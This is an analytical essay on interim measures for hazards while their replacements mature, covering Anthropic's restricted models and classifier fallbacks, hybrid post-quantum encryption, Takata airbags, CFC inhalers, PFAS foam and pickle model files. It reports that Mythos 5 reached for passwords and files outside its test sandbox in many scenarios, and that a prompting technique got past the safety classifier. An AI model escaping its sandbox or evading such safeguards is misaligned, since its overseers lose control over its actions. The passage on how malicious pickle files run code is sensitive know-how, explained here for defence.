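Restricting access to the hazardous component needs no new technology, so it can start immediately. It works best when a small, known group gets much of the benefit and strangers create most of the risk.

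In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a language model good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to help criminals do serious damage. Only selected companies that defend or run important software received it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company wanted safeguards that reliably prevent misuse before it gave everyone a model of this class. In June Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5, under the same restriction, along with a public version called Fable 5. By November organisations could also apply for access through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

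Restricting access fails when the operator can't tell permitted users from the rest. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both new models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut out every user. Because the order took effect immediately, customers who had already built on Fable 5 had no notice period. The model came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

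Vetting users also does nothing about harm that the model causes without being asked. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping, so the figures are weak evidence about routine work. Still, a trustworthy customer could have set off the same behaviour by accident, and a new version of the model reduced it.

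### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with filters around it. These filters, called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that flag requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a message about the switch. Customers who connect their own software get a refusal unless they turn on the same fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

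Biologists and security engineers ask many of the same questions as attackers. A classifier that could accurately tell the two groups apart was not ready in June, so Anthropic launched with a crude one that blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Outside testers soon measured how this affected harmless requests. The most direct measurement is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small self-published test that used 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions.

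| Source of the figure | Requests | Share diverted or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions by early users | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, a testing firm | Tasks in its Intelligence Index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a public test | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| The exam-question test | 120 harmless questions | 36% |

The shares of requests blocked differ mainly because the mix of requests differs. Most people seldom ask about biology, but tests of scientific knowledge contain many biology questions. In the exam-question test, Fable 5 answered all 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and blocked all 15 on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. Even with only 15 questions, this result implies, with 95% confidence, a true blocking rate above 82% for high-school biology. Fable 5 blocked only 11 of the 15 questions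 on virology, a far more dangerous subject.

None of the computer security exam questions were blocked, yet security professionals had many complaints. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, saying that the model refused even to read a blog post. This may be because the exam questions covered concepts, whereas professionals ask the model to carry out tasks.

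If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier diverts to a weaker model will be harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will then divert about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one. This is tolerable only if the weaker model handles them nearly as well. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 56% when the testers counted refusals as failures.

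The weaker model also limits how much safety the arrangement can provide. If the classifier catches a share *d* of harmful requests, then

remaining risk = (1 − *d*) × risk from the main model + *d* × risk from the weaker model

If a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests and sends them to a weaker model that is a fifth as dangerous as the main one, the remaining risk is 0.01 + 0.198, or about 21% of the original. Nearly all of it comes from the weaker model, so even a perfect classifier would only reduce the risk to 20%. Anthropic's own attack tests on Fable 5.1, the September version, fit this pattern. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's reading of the results, points out that every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

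People can also get around the classifier. Amazon researchers found a prompting technique that made Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Their report led to the government's order of 12 June. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. That is a fair point about the size of the danger, though Anthropic had an interest in making it. The company then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of attempts, but it also flags harmless programming work more often.

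### Running the old and new parts together

When two parts can do the same job at the same time, an operator can arrange them so that an attacker has to defeat both. Cryptographers do this in key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. A large enough quantum computer could break the usual method, which relies on elliptic curves. No such machine exists yet, but spies can record messages now and decrypt them later if one is built. The main replacement, ML-KEM, relies on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The US standards agency, NIST, approved it only in 2024, so cryptographers have had much less time to look for weaknesses in it than in the usual method.

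A hybrid key exchange runs both methods and mixes the results:

key = hash(elliptic-curve secret, ML-KEM secret)

Someone who knows only one of the two secrets can't compute the key. The chance that an attacker succeeds is therefore

P(old method broken) × P(new method broken, given that the old one is)

If each method had a 10% chance of failing while the message still mattered, and the failures were independent, the hybrid would have a 1% chance of failing in that time.

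This arrangement proved useful with SIKE, another candidate to replace elliptic-curve key exchange. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of web traffic, tried SIKE on real connections, always paired with an elliptic-curve method. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to a further round of evaluation. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security setting in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

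Researchers had studied the idea behind SIKE for more than ten years without finding this weakness. Anyone who had recorded the 2019 connections could break the SIKE half, but the elliptic-curve half still protected the messages. If the companies had used SIKE alone, the replacement would have been less secure than the part it replaced, because breaking the old method requires a quantum computer.

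### What the lattice results change

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published an attack, found by an internal Claude model, on the kind of lattice problem that underlies ML-KEM. Two weeks earlier it had shown the work to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as a panel of 21 independent cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is nowhere near breaking ML-KEM, but that someone will probably improve it soon.

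Both conclusions follow from how the cost of the attack grows. ML-KEM builds its lattices from blocks of size *n* = 256. If the number of blocks stays fixed, the cost grows roughly as

*n*^(*c* · log *n*)

which is far slower than the exponential growth that cryptographers had expected. With *c* = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the cost at *n* = 256 would be 256^8, or 2^64 steps, which is within reach of large ordinary computers today. In reality *c* and the other hidden factors are enormous. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the smallest version of ML-KEM. An improvement would have to shrink those factors drastically before it mattered in practice. More blocks also make the attack costlier, and ML-KEM's higher security levels use more blocks, so it makes sense that CIRG recommends the highest level an application can support.

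The usual hybrid of ML-KEM and elliptic-curve cryptography gives no extra protection against this attack, because any quantum computer able to run it could break the elliptic-curve half with far less effort. The elliptic-curve half protects against a break of ML-KEM on ordinary computers, like the one that ended SIKE. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices by ordinary computers, with running times that grow slightly more slowly than exponentially, so this protection is still worth having.

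CIRG encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. To help against quantum computers, both halves have to resist them. One half could be ML-KEM and the other HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes and which NIST chose as a backup in 2025. The second half could instead use lattices without the special block structure, and some of Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for their security. But a discovery that affected all lattices could then break both halves together.

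Cryptographers were arguing about hybrids before these results. In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* disputed a defence of using ML-KEM alone. The defence was that nobody had an attack that exploited the block structure at the sizes in use. That is still true, but it is less reassuring now that an attack exploits the structure at much larger sizes. Critics of hybrids, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), object that they add complexity and require a second migration to remove the old half. Hybrids add little data, since the elliptic-curve method adds 32 bytes to the first message, compared with 1,184 for the middle version of ML-KEM.

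A hybrid also protects a connection only if both computers support it. Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare use quantum-resistant encryption. Most of these are probably hybrid, because the major browsers adopted that form. But only 18% of the websites' own servers behind Cloudflare support such encryption. A message may therefore have this protection between the browser and Cloudflare but not between Cloudflare and the website's server.

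Rushing a replacement is itself risky. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises organisations that already use ML-KEM to change nothing for now, because they are more likely to lose data through a mistake in a rushed change than through the new attack.

### Fitting a fresh copy of the same part

Replacing a dangerous part with an identical new one can protect people if the part becomes dangerous only with age. The best-known example is airbags made by the Japanese company Takata.

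An airbag's inflator is a metal canister of propellant, which burns in a fraction of a second and fills the bag with gas. Takata used ammonium nitrate, which is cheap but sensitive to moisture. Years of humid air and daily heating and cooling make the propellant tablets porous. They then burn too fast, and the canister can burst and throw metal fragments at the driver. At least 28 people in the United States have died this way.

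Honda began the first small recall of Takata's airbag inflators in 2008. The recalls grew to cover about 67 million inflators in the United States, in cars from 19 manufacturers, and regulators scheduled the last groups for the end of 2019. Nobody could make that many safe replacements quickly, because Takata's competitors had to expand their factories and needed a design that fitted each type of airbag and passed its tests.

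Some cars received new Takata inflators of the same type, on the understanding that a second recall would follow. This was defensible because investigators estimated that the worst inflators took at least six years or so to become dangerous in the hottest and most humid states, and much longer in cool ones. A 12-year-old car in Florida with a new inflator was, in this respect, as safe as a new car. If the lasting replacement arrived within three or four years, the inflator could be replaced before it became dangerous. Disconnecting the airbag would also have removed the danger, but it would have left the driver without an airbag in a crash.

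The argument for installing a new copy of a hazardous part depends on that copy being sound at the start. In January 2019 a replacement airbag inflator burst in a Honda in Maryland and injured the driver. It was a later Takata design with a drying agent, which Honda had expected to last, but Takata's factory in Mexico had let in too much moisture during assembly. Two months later Honda recalled about 1.1 million cars in the United States that had received such inflators, most of them as replacements in earlier recalls.

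Protection also depends on the owner bringing the car back for a second repair. A driver who has already taken a car in for an airbag recall can easily assume that a second letter is a mistake, and by then the car may have a new owner. By 2024, 16 years after the first recall, manufacturers had replaced more than four-fifths of the recalled inflators in the United States, but roughly 6 million cars on the road still had an open Takata recall.

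Replacing a dangerous model or file format with a fresh copy doesn't help, because software doesn't wear out. Encryption, however, does weaken over time as attackers' methods and computers improve. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the NSA suggested larger versions of established methods as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch to quantum-resistant ones. One example is RSA, a widely used older method, with 3,072-bit keys. By standard estimates, going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits makes RSA about 65,000 times harder to break on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer would need only three or four times as many steps, so the larger key adds very little protection against quantum attacks. Those attacks are also becoming more efficient. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a November 2026 paper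 that used AI to improve the theoretical attack on 2,048-bit RSA.

### Do interim measures become permanent?

Critics argue that interim measures remove the pressure to finish the replacement. Once the danger seems under control, they say, managers move money and staff elsewhere, and the hazardous component stays for good.

How much this matters depends on how well the measure works. Suppose the component does harm at a steady rate and the measure prevents a share *r* of it. Total harm is then lower than with no measure at all, unless the wait for the replacement grows by more than a factor of

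1 / (1 − *r*)

A measure that prevents 90% of the harm is worth having even if it makes the project take nine times as long, but one that prevents only half does more harm than good if the wait more than doubles. This calculation doesn't fit Takata's fresh inflators, because they prevented nearly all the harm at first but less as they aged.

The objection has some support. Recycled halon has let manufacturers keep putting halon in new aircraft for more than 30 years. Once a car had a fresh Takata inflator, neither its manufacturer nor its owner saw it as urgent any longer. But the fresh inflators can't explain most of the delay in the Takata recalls, because millions of owners never came in even for a first repair.

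By contrast, Anthropic improved the interim measure for Fable 5. In August, 59 days after the launch, it introduced a more accurate biology classifier that cut diversions in that field by about 85%. In November, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Wrong diversions annoyed paying customers, so the company running the interim measure had a reason to improve it. For halon and Takata, much of the harm from waiting fell on other people.

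The same figures can also be read less favourably. Anthropic has made the classifiers less of a nuisance, but they are still needed because the model behind them is as capable of harm as before. As users complain less, there is less pressure to find something better. Professional biologists still can't use Fable for much of their work. In November, seven months after the first restriction, organisations still needed approval to use Mythos directly. However, Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Enterprise customers could use it through a tool that scans code for security flaws, without joining the cybersecurity programme.

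Hybrid encryption may well stay for decades, but this would do little harm, since the old half doesn't weaken the new one. It also hasn't made people complacent so far. After the November results, Cloudflare moved its date for replacing the certificates that prove a website's identity from about 2029 to 2027, even though it already used quantum-resistant encryption by default. Hybrid key exchange doesn't protect those certificates, so replacing them was still urgent.

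Governments are also pressing for faster replacement. US federal agencies must move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030 and to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031, with the rest to follow by 2035. NIST (2026) called on organisations to speed up their plans, and according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, the agency will set a faster timetable for retiring the old methods. It has not yet given dates.

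## When should the hazardous part go before its replacement is reliable?

While a replacement is still unreliable, an operator can keep the old part and limit its danger, switch to the unproven part, or do without both. The best choice is usually the one that causes the least harm per month, but if switching itself causes harm, the benefit must last enough months to make up for it. The US government has handled this decision in two ways. The drug regulator allowed ozone-damaging asthma inhalers until their replacements met a list of conditions. Congress gave the military a deadline to stop using toxic firefighting foam, and later moved the deadline.

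### Comparing harm per month

Suppose a chatbot that answers medical questions harms two people a month, even with interim measures in place. An unproven new chatbot would harm 1.5 a month. Closing the service would harm four a month, because some patients would get advice too late. If a reliable replacement is *T* months away, keeping the old chatbot until then would harm 2*T* people, switching to the new one would harm 1.5*T*, and closing the service would harm 4*T*. Switching harms the fewest people however long the wait is, because all three totals are proportional to *T*.

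The length of the wait starts to matter when the switch itself does harm. Like the Pentagon staff who were used to Claude's errors, nurses may miss the new chatbot's mistakes for the first few weeks. If this one-off harm is *S*, the total for switching becomes *S* + 1.5*T*, and the operator should switch early only if

*T* > *S* / (monthly harm of old part − monthly harm of new part)

With *S* = 3, that gives 3 / (2 − 1.5) = 6 months. If the reliable replacement is four months away, keeping the old chatbot harms eight people and switching harms nine. If it is a year away, the figures are 24 and 21.

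*S* should include only harm that the operator would avoid by waiting. If developers will keep improving the new chatbot until it is reliable, the nurses will have to get used to it sooner or later, so *S* may be close to zero. If a third chatbot will eventually replace both, switching now puts the nurses through two changes instead of one.

Better interim measures can make it safer to keep the hazardous part until its replacement is reliable. If a new filter cut the old chatbot's harm from two people a month to one, the old chatbot would be safer than the new one, and switching early would not be justified however long it took to make the new one reliable.

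The operator also has to repeat the calculation when the expected wait changes, counting only the time remaining and not the time already spent waiting. An operator that expects a reliable replacement in four months is right to keep the old part. If the replacement then fails a test and the expected wait grows to a year, the operator should switch.

### Unknown, lasting and unequal harm

Nobody knows the new part's harm rate exactly before people use it. In the example, the new chatbot's rate of 1.5 might be the average of two equally likely rates, 0.5 and 2.5. With a year to wait, switching to the new chatbot and staying with it still harms 21 people on average. But if three months of use would reveal the true rate, and the operator could then switch back without causing extra harm, the average falls to about 19. Uncertainty about the new part is therefore a reason to try it early, provided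 the operator can return to the old one and the harm in the meantime is not catastrophic.

The sum also leaves out harm that continues after the month ends, such as the harm from the foam that US military bases have long used on fuel fires. The foam contains PFAS, persistent fluorine compounds that can stay in the groundwater for decades after a single large fire. USA Today's *U.S. military bases delay cleanup of toxic "forever chemicals"*, from July 2026, describes a family near an Army base in Washington state whose well is contaminated and who will not get a permanent repair until after 2042. A fair comparison of the foams would have to count all the future harm from each month's use.

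Adding up harms hides who suffers them. PFAS foam can contaminate the drinking water of people who live near a base, while people trapped in a burning aircraft need the foam that works fastest. Firefighters are at risk both from PFAS and from a foam that works slowly. *Pentagon Likely to Continue Using PFAS-Based Firefighting Foam for 2 More Years* (2024) mentions a study that linked PFAS to testicular cancer in military firefighters, who also have to stand closest to the fire if a new foam is slow. A fire chief and a family with a contaminated well could agree on every number and still disagree about when to switch.

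### Regrettable substitution

In a regrettable substitution, the new part turns out to be as harmful as the old one, or harmful in a new way. The standard example is the replacement of bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of hard plastics and till-receipt coatings that can mimic the hormone oestrogen. When customers and regulators turned against BPA, some manufacturers switched to bisphenol S and advertised their products as BPA-free. In a 2015 review, Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden found that bisphenol S had hormonal effects about as strong as BPA's.

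The two molecules have very similar structures, which made bisphenol S an easy substitute and is probably also why the two act on the body in similar ways. Any drop-in replacement can have the same problem, since a part similar enough to fit in the old one's place may also share its hazard.

Some hazards take decades to appear. According to FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2005), CFCs came into use in the early 1930s to replace dangerous refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. Scientists discovered only in the mid-1970s that CFCs damage the ozone layer, long after any practical trial period would have ended.

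Other cases are easier to foresee. In 2017 the US Navy limited two of the best-studied PFAS, PFOA and PFOS, in its firefighting foam. GAO's *Firefighting Foam* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, says that the military had already switched from the older foam to one with less PFAS, rinsing its equipment several times. But the newer foam still contains PFAS, so the military now has to replace it too. The current law requires a foam without any fluorine, which rules out all PFAS. A rule like this can't exclude every new kind of harm, but it stops manufacturers from replacing one member of a suspect chemical family with another.

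In the switching formula, a regrettable substitution is one where the new part does at least as much harm per month as the old part, so the operator never recovers *S*. The cheapest protection is to test the candidate specifically for the old part's hazard, which the makers of BPA-free products could have done before they switched.

### Conditions for ending CFC inhalers

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 but exempted several medical uses, including asthma inhalers. These inhalers used pressurised CFCs to push a measured dose of medicine into the lungs. Albuterol, their most common medicine, can save a life during an asthma attack, so a shortage or a bad replacement could have killed people.

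The 1978 rule explained how to add an exemption but not how to remove one. FDA, which regulates medicines as well as medical devices, added exemptions until 1996. It started work on a removal procedure in 1997, received almost 10,000 comments on its first outline, and finished in 2002. To end an exemption under that procedure, FDA had to find that:

- a CFC-free product with the same medicine was on sale for the same illness, taken the same way and about as convenient (or two such products, if there were several approved CFC versions);
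- manufacturers could make enough for everyone who needed it, or would be able to by the end date;
- there was adequate evidence from real use in the United States;
- the available products would adequately serve the patients who had needed the old one.

Albuterol came in several CFC versions, so the FDA needed two replacements. It had approved the first in August 1996, and the second went on sale in February 2002. A third arrived in December 2004, but the FDA refused to count it because patients hadn't used it for long enough.

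FDA had to decide what "about as convenient" meant when patients complained about the new inhalers. One objected that a new inhaler took more force to press, but about 20 people with experience of the new inhalers wrote in, and only that one found this a problem. Another complained that patients could no longer check whether the canister was empty by seeing if it floated in water. FDA replied that this test had never been accurate for the old inhalers either, and could damage them.

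Production capacity was a harder problem. GlaxoSmithKline was making about 300,000 CFC-free albuterol inhalers a year at a factory equipped to make 15 million, while the country needed roughly 50 million. The company had little reason to make more while patients could still buy CFC inhalers, including cheaper generics. GlaxoSmithKline and its competitor Schering said they could meet demand by the end of 2005, but would reconsider their expansion if FDA chose a much later end date. The supply condition was unlikely to be met before FDA set a date, so FDA's rule accepted capacity that did not exist yet.

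In April 2005 the FDA set the date at 31 December 2008, almost four years ahead. Providers give far less notice before they retire a language model.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 1978 | FDA bans CFC propellants but exempts inhalers |
| August 1996 | FDA approves the first CFC-free albuterol inhaler |
| July 2002 | FDA adopts its conditions for ending an exemption |
| January 2003 | Patients' and doctors' groups ask FDA to end the one for albuterol |
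| 31 December 2008 | CFC albuterol inhalers leave the market |
| 31 December 2011 | Epinephrine inhalers follow |
| 31 December 2013 | The last two CFC inhalers, Combivent and Maxair, follow |

More than 17 years passed between the approval of the first CFC-free albuterol inhaler and the withdrawal of the last CFC inhaler. The conditions explain only part of that time. For nearly six of those years the FDA had no procedure for ending an exemption, and it then took until 2005 to decide on albuterol.

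FDA used a looser test for some of the later products. In 2008, it ended the exemption for epinephrine, an older asthma medicine sold without a prescription, after concluding that there were "no substantial technical barriers" to making it without CFCs, although no CFC-free version was on sale yet. The CFC version went off sale at the end of 2011, and FDA did not approve a CFC-free one until November 2018. Many doctors considered albuterol a better treatment, but it required a prescription, so some people without a doctor had neither medicine.

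In 2010, FDA applied similar reasoning to the remaining seven types and gave them separate end dates, starting that June. Combivent, one of the two that lasted until 2013, had a new propellant-free version by then. Maxair had no direct successor, so its users had to switch to another medicine.

Even for albuterol, FDA's conditions did not protect patients from higher prices. FDA had expected patents to keep generic versions of the new inhalers off the market, and it approved the first one only in 2020. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that found the ban had raised costs for people with asthma. The average amount that insured patients paid for an albuterol inhaler rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban. A medicine that patients can't afford does not serve them adequately, so a regulator relying on such a condition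 needs to look at prices as well as supply.

### A deadline for firefighting foam

The US military adopted PFAS foam after a fire on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal killed 134 people in 1967. Firefighting foam covers burning fuel with a blanket that holds in the flammable vapour. PFAS foam also spreads a thin film over the fuel, and its blanket lasts longer.

In December 2019 Congress ordered the Pentagon to stop using this foam at its bases after 1 October 2024. The Pentagon could extend the deadline twice, by a year each time, and ships at sea were exempt. Congress also required a fluorine-free foam to be available by October 2023. In March 2021 the Pentagon had six candidates, but according to GAO none could fully meet its requirements.

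The Pentagon approved a replacement foam in September 2023, a month before the legal deadline, and its approved list had six by autumn 2025. It had made approval easier in 2022 by telling the Navy to focus the new standard on a few priorities, chiefly putting out burning jet fuel. The resulting standard does not require a foam to work in extreme heat or cold, or with seawater. The deadline may therefore have influenced the standard as well as the foam.

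These gaps matter for certain portable military systems, which need foam that is already mixed with water. The approved foams can't be premixed, and Army units often work where there is no fresh water. In 2024, officials told GAO that if the Army found no suitable replacement by October 2026, it would have to stop using this equipment until it did.

The new foam works for most fire engines, but crews need more of it and have to learn a different technique. Brian Taylor, the state fire marshal of North Carolina, warns that a fire "can flare up" under the new foam. Joseph Speranza, a fire chief in New Jersey, says fires can take up to twice as long to extinguish under some conditions (ABC News, *Many fire departments face challenges with new, safer firefighting foams*, December 2026).

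In 2022 the Pentagon had planned on a drop-in replacement that would need no changes to existing equipment. By 2023 it expected minor modifications. GAO lists further costs:

- The new foam cost between 16% and 21% more than the old one, depending on the container.
- Foams from different manufacturers can't share a system, so changing brands later means rinsing the equipment and disposing of the waste again.
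- The military had not fully trained its firefighters to use the new foam.
- The Pentagon estimated the whole change at more than $2.1 billion, and had not finished counting.

The second cost is *S* recurring, since a base that buys an early foam may have to pay to switch again if a better one appears.

The Air Force decided to use water instead of foam in most aircraft hangars. Its risk assessment found that water systems, along with other precautions, put people and buildings at no greater risk than foam. The Navy has similar plans. The best choice for the hangars was therefore available all along, and the Air Force didn't need to wait for a better foam. GAO does not say whether anyone had considered this before the ban, but a deadline is a good time to ask whether a hazardous part is still necessary.

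### What happened in October 2026

The Pentagon used both of its extensions, which moved the deadline to 1 October 2026. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), reports that by the end of September 2025 it had converted 86% of its fire engines and similar vehicles but only about 20% of its buildings. A crew can take a fire engine out of service for a few days, whereas a building needs fire protection throughout the work.

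In December 2025, before the last extension ran out, Congress moved the basic deadline to 1 October 2026 and allowed two more one-year extensions, to 2027 and 2028. Bloomberg Law's *Defense Policy Bill Demands PFAS Cleanup Strategy, Transparency* (2025) reported that the bill would also let the military keep buying PFAS foam for years longer than Congress had planned. Extensions alone could not have lifted the limit on purchases, and GAO had pointed out that under that limit, systems that depended on the old foam would become useless once the existing stock was gone.

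In 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that it needed at least one more year to replace its old firefighting foam. Undersecretary Michael Duffey wrote that the work was "complex and time-consuming" because about 1,000 facilities and more than 7,400 vehicles and other mobile systems had to remain ready to fight fires throughout. The old foam therefore stayed in use after October 2026, and the Army did not have to put its portable equipment into storage.

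The Environmental Working Group, which campaigns against PFAS, called the change a step backward. Its *Congress opens door to more ‘forever chemicals’ contamination at military bases* (2025) argues that the change will expose more communities to PFAS and add to a $51 billion backlog of environmental cleanup. The added harm depends on how much foam the military releases. Crews may no longer train with PFAS foam unless they can contain all of it, and this interim measure has probably removed much of the routine pollution. Foam can still be released during fires and accidental spills.

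State governments have been stricter with local fire departments. New Jersey will ban PFAS foam on 31 December 2026 and has already been collecting it. The state set aside only $625,000 to help departments buy the new kind, and officials are working on a bill for about $9.5 million. In September, Speranza's crew in Hawthorne fought a large fire in a tyre shop with apartments above it, after losing their old foam and before receiving the new kind. He told ABC News that foam would probably have contained the fire much faster, though this is one chief's judgement of one fire. Unlike the Air Force with its hangars, the state had not decided that doing without foam was safe.

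### Do deadlines or conditions work better?

The main argument for a fixed deadline is that it forces development. Companies won't pay for a factory, or customers for a conversion, while the old part is legal and cheaper. The argument for waiting until certain conditions are met is that nobody can schedule an invention, so a fixed date may force people to switch to something unsafe or go without. The FDA made this case in 1999, when it proposed conditions to make sure patients had adequate treatments throughout the change.

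A firm deadline can be worth the risk if it speeds up the work enough. The chatbot example shows this, if we leave aside the unproven replacement. The old chatbot harms two people a month, and closing the service harms four. Without a deadline, a reliable replacement takes 36 months, so 72 people are harmed. With a deadline at 24 months, developers finish in time with probability *p*. If they succeed, 48 people are harmed. If they fail, patients have no service for the last 12 months and 96 people are harmed. The deadline reduces harm on average if *p* is more than 50%.

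Granting a 12-month extension whenever the replacement is late would cut total harm in the bad case from 96 people to 72, but developers who expect an extension may not hurry. If *p* is 70% under a firm deadline, the average harm is about 62 people. Offering extensions leads to lower average harm unless it reduces *p* to below 40%, so in this example extensions are worth offering even if they weaken the incentive considerably.

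The switch to fluorine-free firefighting foam supports part of the case for deadlines. The Pentagon went from having no adequate replacement to approving one in two and a half years, just in time for the legal deadline, and two years later most of its fire engines had switched. But research on fluorine-free foam had begun before the law, and several states were banning the old foam at the same time, so the progress wasn't due to the law alone. The deadline did much less to speed the switch in buildings and in the Army's portable equipment. A deadline also can't create a missing technology, and aviation still had no replacement for halon in cargo holds when the 2024 cut-off passed.

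The inhalers are better evidence for conditions, at least where FDA applied them strictly. When CFC albuterol inhalers were withdrawn, users had two replacements that had already been in use for years. But the withdrawal came more than 12 years after the first replacement was approved, and the conditions gave companies no reason to hurry until FDA added a date. The epinephrine case shows that the wording of a condition matters a great deal, because a weaker condition allowed the old inhaler to be withdrawn seven years before its successor was approved.

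Both approaches combined a deadline with a review of evidence. FDA checked its conditions first, then set a firm date that left factories time to expand. Congress set a date first, but required the Pentagon to justify each extension with evidence of progress, an updated timetable and a list of the equipment that still needed the old foam. FDA's order suits a part whose replacement already works, because the remaining obstacle is getting people to make and buy it. Where no replacement works yet, an early deadline can help start the search for one, but the authority has to decide in advance what happens if the search fails.

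Setting separate dates for easy and hard uses would also help. Pennsylvania did something like this in October 2026, when it banned the use of PFAS firefighting foam from January 2028 but exempted airports, chemical plants and oil refineries, where fuel and chemical fires are most dangerous (WPSU, *Pennsylvania restricts use of PFAS chemicals in firefighting foam*, 2026). The Pentagon's second extension, by contrast, covered both buildings and mobile equipment, although 86% of the fire engines and similar vehicles had changed over within two months of it. A narrower extension could have ended the use of PFAS foam in ordinary fire engines in 2025 or soon after, while leaving more time for the buildings.

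## Why do old parts stay in use after a safer one works, and what speeds their removal?

In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a file format for AI models that cannot run hidden code. Two and a half years later, 44.9% of the popular model repositories on its site still held files in pickle, an older format that can. Safetensors worked, and a free tool could convert many models automatically. But many owners ignored the tool's proposed conversions, older programs still requested pickle files, and safetensors couldn't store everything that pickle could.

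People may also keep an old part because they like it, as OpenAI found when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Removal has gone faster where new work uses the safer part by default. In 2026, AI began to rewrite large old programs in days or months, which shortens the programming but not necessarily the rest of the replacement.

### How a model file can run hidden code

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, but pickle can store almost any Python object, including objects that need a function to rebuild them. A pickle file is therefore a list of instructions, and Python carries them out one by one when somebody opens the file. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe how these instructions can run any function on the computer:

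1. One instruction names a function, and Python imports it.
2. Other instructions supply the function's inputs.
3. A further instruction calls the function with those inputs.

A harmless pickle file might use its loading steps to call a function that reads the model's weights. An attacker can instead make the file call the function that passes commands to the operating system. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model file with an added command that deletes everything on the user's disk when the user loads the model. Researchers have found real pickle files on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the computer.

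A safetensors file contains no instructions. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), it starts with a short text header that describes each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loading software copies the numbers into memory and cannot call functions named in the file.

A safetensors file can't hold a model's architecture or any custom objects, so these have to come from somewhere else. Some models come with their own Python code, which can run when somebody loads them, even if the weights are in a safer file. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) examines this risk.

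### Why the old files stay

Kellas and colleagues checked the file formats in repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month ten times over about two years. At the last check, in March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories held pickle files and 21% held only pickle files. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) notes that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the same period. But 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion were from repositories that also offered safetensors, and the count doesn't show which file people loaded.

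Hugging Face's conversion tool makes a safetensors copy of a model and sends the owner a request to add it. By August 2024 the tool had done this for 35,094 repositories. Casey, Damian and colleagues found that 83.5% of the requests were still open and owners had accepted only 13.9%. Anyone can start a conversion for any public model, so many requests probably went to people who hadn't asked for one or had stopped maintaining the model. Of the requests made by Hugging Face's own staff, 93% were accepted. The overall acceptance rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

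It is hard to know why owners refused or ignored the requests, because only 27 of the requests had two or more comments from people. In those discussions, developers wanted to check the new file before accepting it, and some had good reason, because a few converted models crashed or gave worse results than the originals. The conversion tool also had a security problem, since it had to open a pickle file to convert it. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed how a malicious file could hijack the conversion service.

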